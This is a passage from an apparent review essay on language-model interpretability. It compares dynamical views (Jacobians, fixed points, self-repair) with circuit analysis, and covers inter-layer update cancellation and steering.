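The dynamical view has worked best in looped models. Huang and colleagues used fixed points to predict when a model can discard the caches from earlier passes, though the prediction needed refining because having a fixed point turned out not to be enough. A list of important heads would not have been enough to make this prediction, because whether the caches can be discarded depends on how close the whole state is to settling. In the permutation puzzles of Zhang and colleagues, the way settling times grew with the length of the list helped show that the models worked through it in order.

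Predictions about ordinary models have fared worse. In 2026, Fernando and Guitchounts reasoned that the layers where their groups of correlated units change most might be where the Jacobians change most, but the two changes were correlated only at chance level in every model. The groups did explain more of the Jacobians' variance than random groups of the same size. But this held in all 32 layers of untrained OLMo, where the effect was largest, so training can't be the cause.

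Many other results, such as rotation counts, "attractor basins" and the conservation-law analogy, only redescribe the data in dynamical terms, without predicting the result of a new experiment. The teleporting experiment disturbed the model, but tracked its recovery in only two of 4,096 dimensions.

### What each side can answer

Advocates of the dynamical view argue that important behaviour may be collective. Llama 7B has about 350,000 MLP neurons, and the ones that repair damage can differ from prompt to prompt. A Jacobian summarizes how the neurons together respond to any small disturbance, though Fernando and Guitchounts consider this an open question.

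Sceptics can reply that a summary of the dynamics doesn't identify a mechanism. Two models can shrink disturbances at the same rate while computing entirely different things, and anyone who wants to correct a particular mistake needs to know which part of the model to change. Circuit analysis can also be used when the neurons involved vary, by describing a type of neuron, as Rushing and Nanda do with erasure neurons.

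Sceptics also object to two-dimensional pictures and weak null models, such as shuffles that destroy the pattern random steps would produce. These are faults of particular studies, and advocates can point to newer work that uses full Jacobians and untrained checkpoints. But stricter controls have also eliminated some claims, including the idea that training makes late layers symmetric.

Circuit analysis has its own problem, because removing a component measures both the component's contribution and the model's response to losing it. A head with a large direct effect would look unimportant if the model fully compensated for its removal. Rushing and Nanda think this rarely hides the most important components, because compensation is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest. Components of borderline importance are more likely to be missed.

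Removing a component can also put the model in a state that no text would produce. Replacing a helpful head's output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit, because the residual stream vector became shorter and normalization scaled up the other components' contributions. Circuit researchers therefore have to understand how the model responds to disturbances before they can interpret their experiments.

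To distinguish between the two accounts of self-repair, researchers could remove a head, hold the known backup heads and erasure neurons at their original outputs, and measure how much recovery remains, both in the logit and in the distance between full states. If almost none remains, those components explain the recovery. If most remains, many small responses must be responsible, and a collective description would be more useful.

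### Using a Jacobian to find a circuit

The two approaches can also work together. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's updates, even in undamaged models, in five of seven model families (all but GPT-2 and Phi). The average cosine between the updates was about -0.2, and the effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. In OLMo 7B, it was not visible after 5% of training but had begun to appear by 21%.

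The researchers multiplied one layer's update by factors from 0 to 2 to test whether the next layer responds directly to it. The next layer opposed the update more strongly as the factor increased. When they removed the update, the next layer instead added something in the removed update's direction, as in self-repair.

They then used the Jacobian $J$ of the next layer's update to find which directions that layer opposes. They averaged $J$ with its transpose and looked at the 50 eigenvectors along which the earlier layer's update was largest. When the layers cancelled each other, the eigenvalues clustered near -1 and 0.5, so the next layer opposed some directions and strengthened others. When they did not, the eigenvalues clustered near 0. The 50 directions accounted for only a little over 15% of the update's variance.

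An eigenvalue of -1 seems to mean that the next layer deletes what it receives in that direction. But averaging with the transpose hides anything the layer writes elsewhere. Take

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 5 \\ -5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a layer's update has the Jacobian $J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 5 \\ -5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$. A disturbance of (1, 0) in the stream changes the update by (-1, -5), which leaves (0, -5), so the disturbance ends up in a different direction and five times as long. The average of $J$ and its transpose misses this, because its only eigenvalue is -1, which would mean that the layer deletes the disturbance. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the Jacobians of the updates in Llama 3.1 8B are far from symmetric, so a layer in that model could be moving information that it seems to delete.

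Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove all but "million". They say they have not tested this idea. Circuit analysis could test it by finding which neurons write against the opposed directions and checking whether they remove a different feature when the context changes. The MLP blocks are the place to start, because their updates oppose those of the preceding attention and MLP blocks, while the attention blocks tend to reinforce one another.

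*Truth as a Trajectory* proposes a similar combination. Researchers would replace the outputs of individual heads and MLP blocks and see which replacements change how the classifier labels an answer. This could locate the causes of errors as well as detect them, provided that the same replacements also change the model's own answer.

Jacobians might also help with steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a feature's vector to the residual stream. Patrawala and colleagues cite work in which steering required up to ten times the feature's highest normal value, and suggest that the next layer may be cancelling the addition. They propose adding vectors in directions that the next layer leaves unchanged. Circuit methods would identify a feature worth changing, and the full Jacobian would show whether the next layer preserves the change or turns it into a different one.
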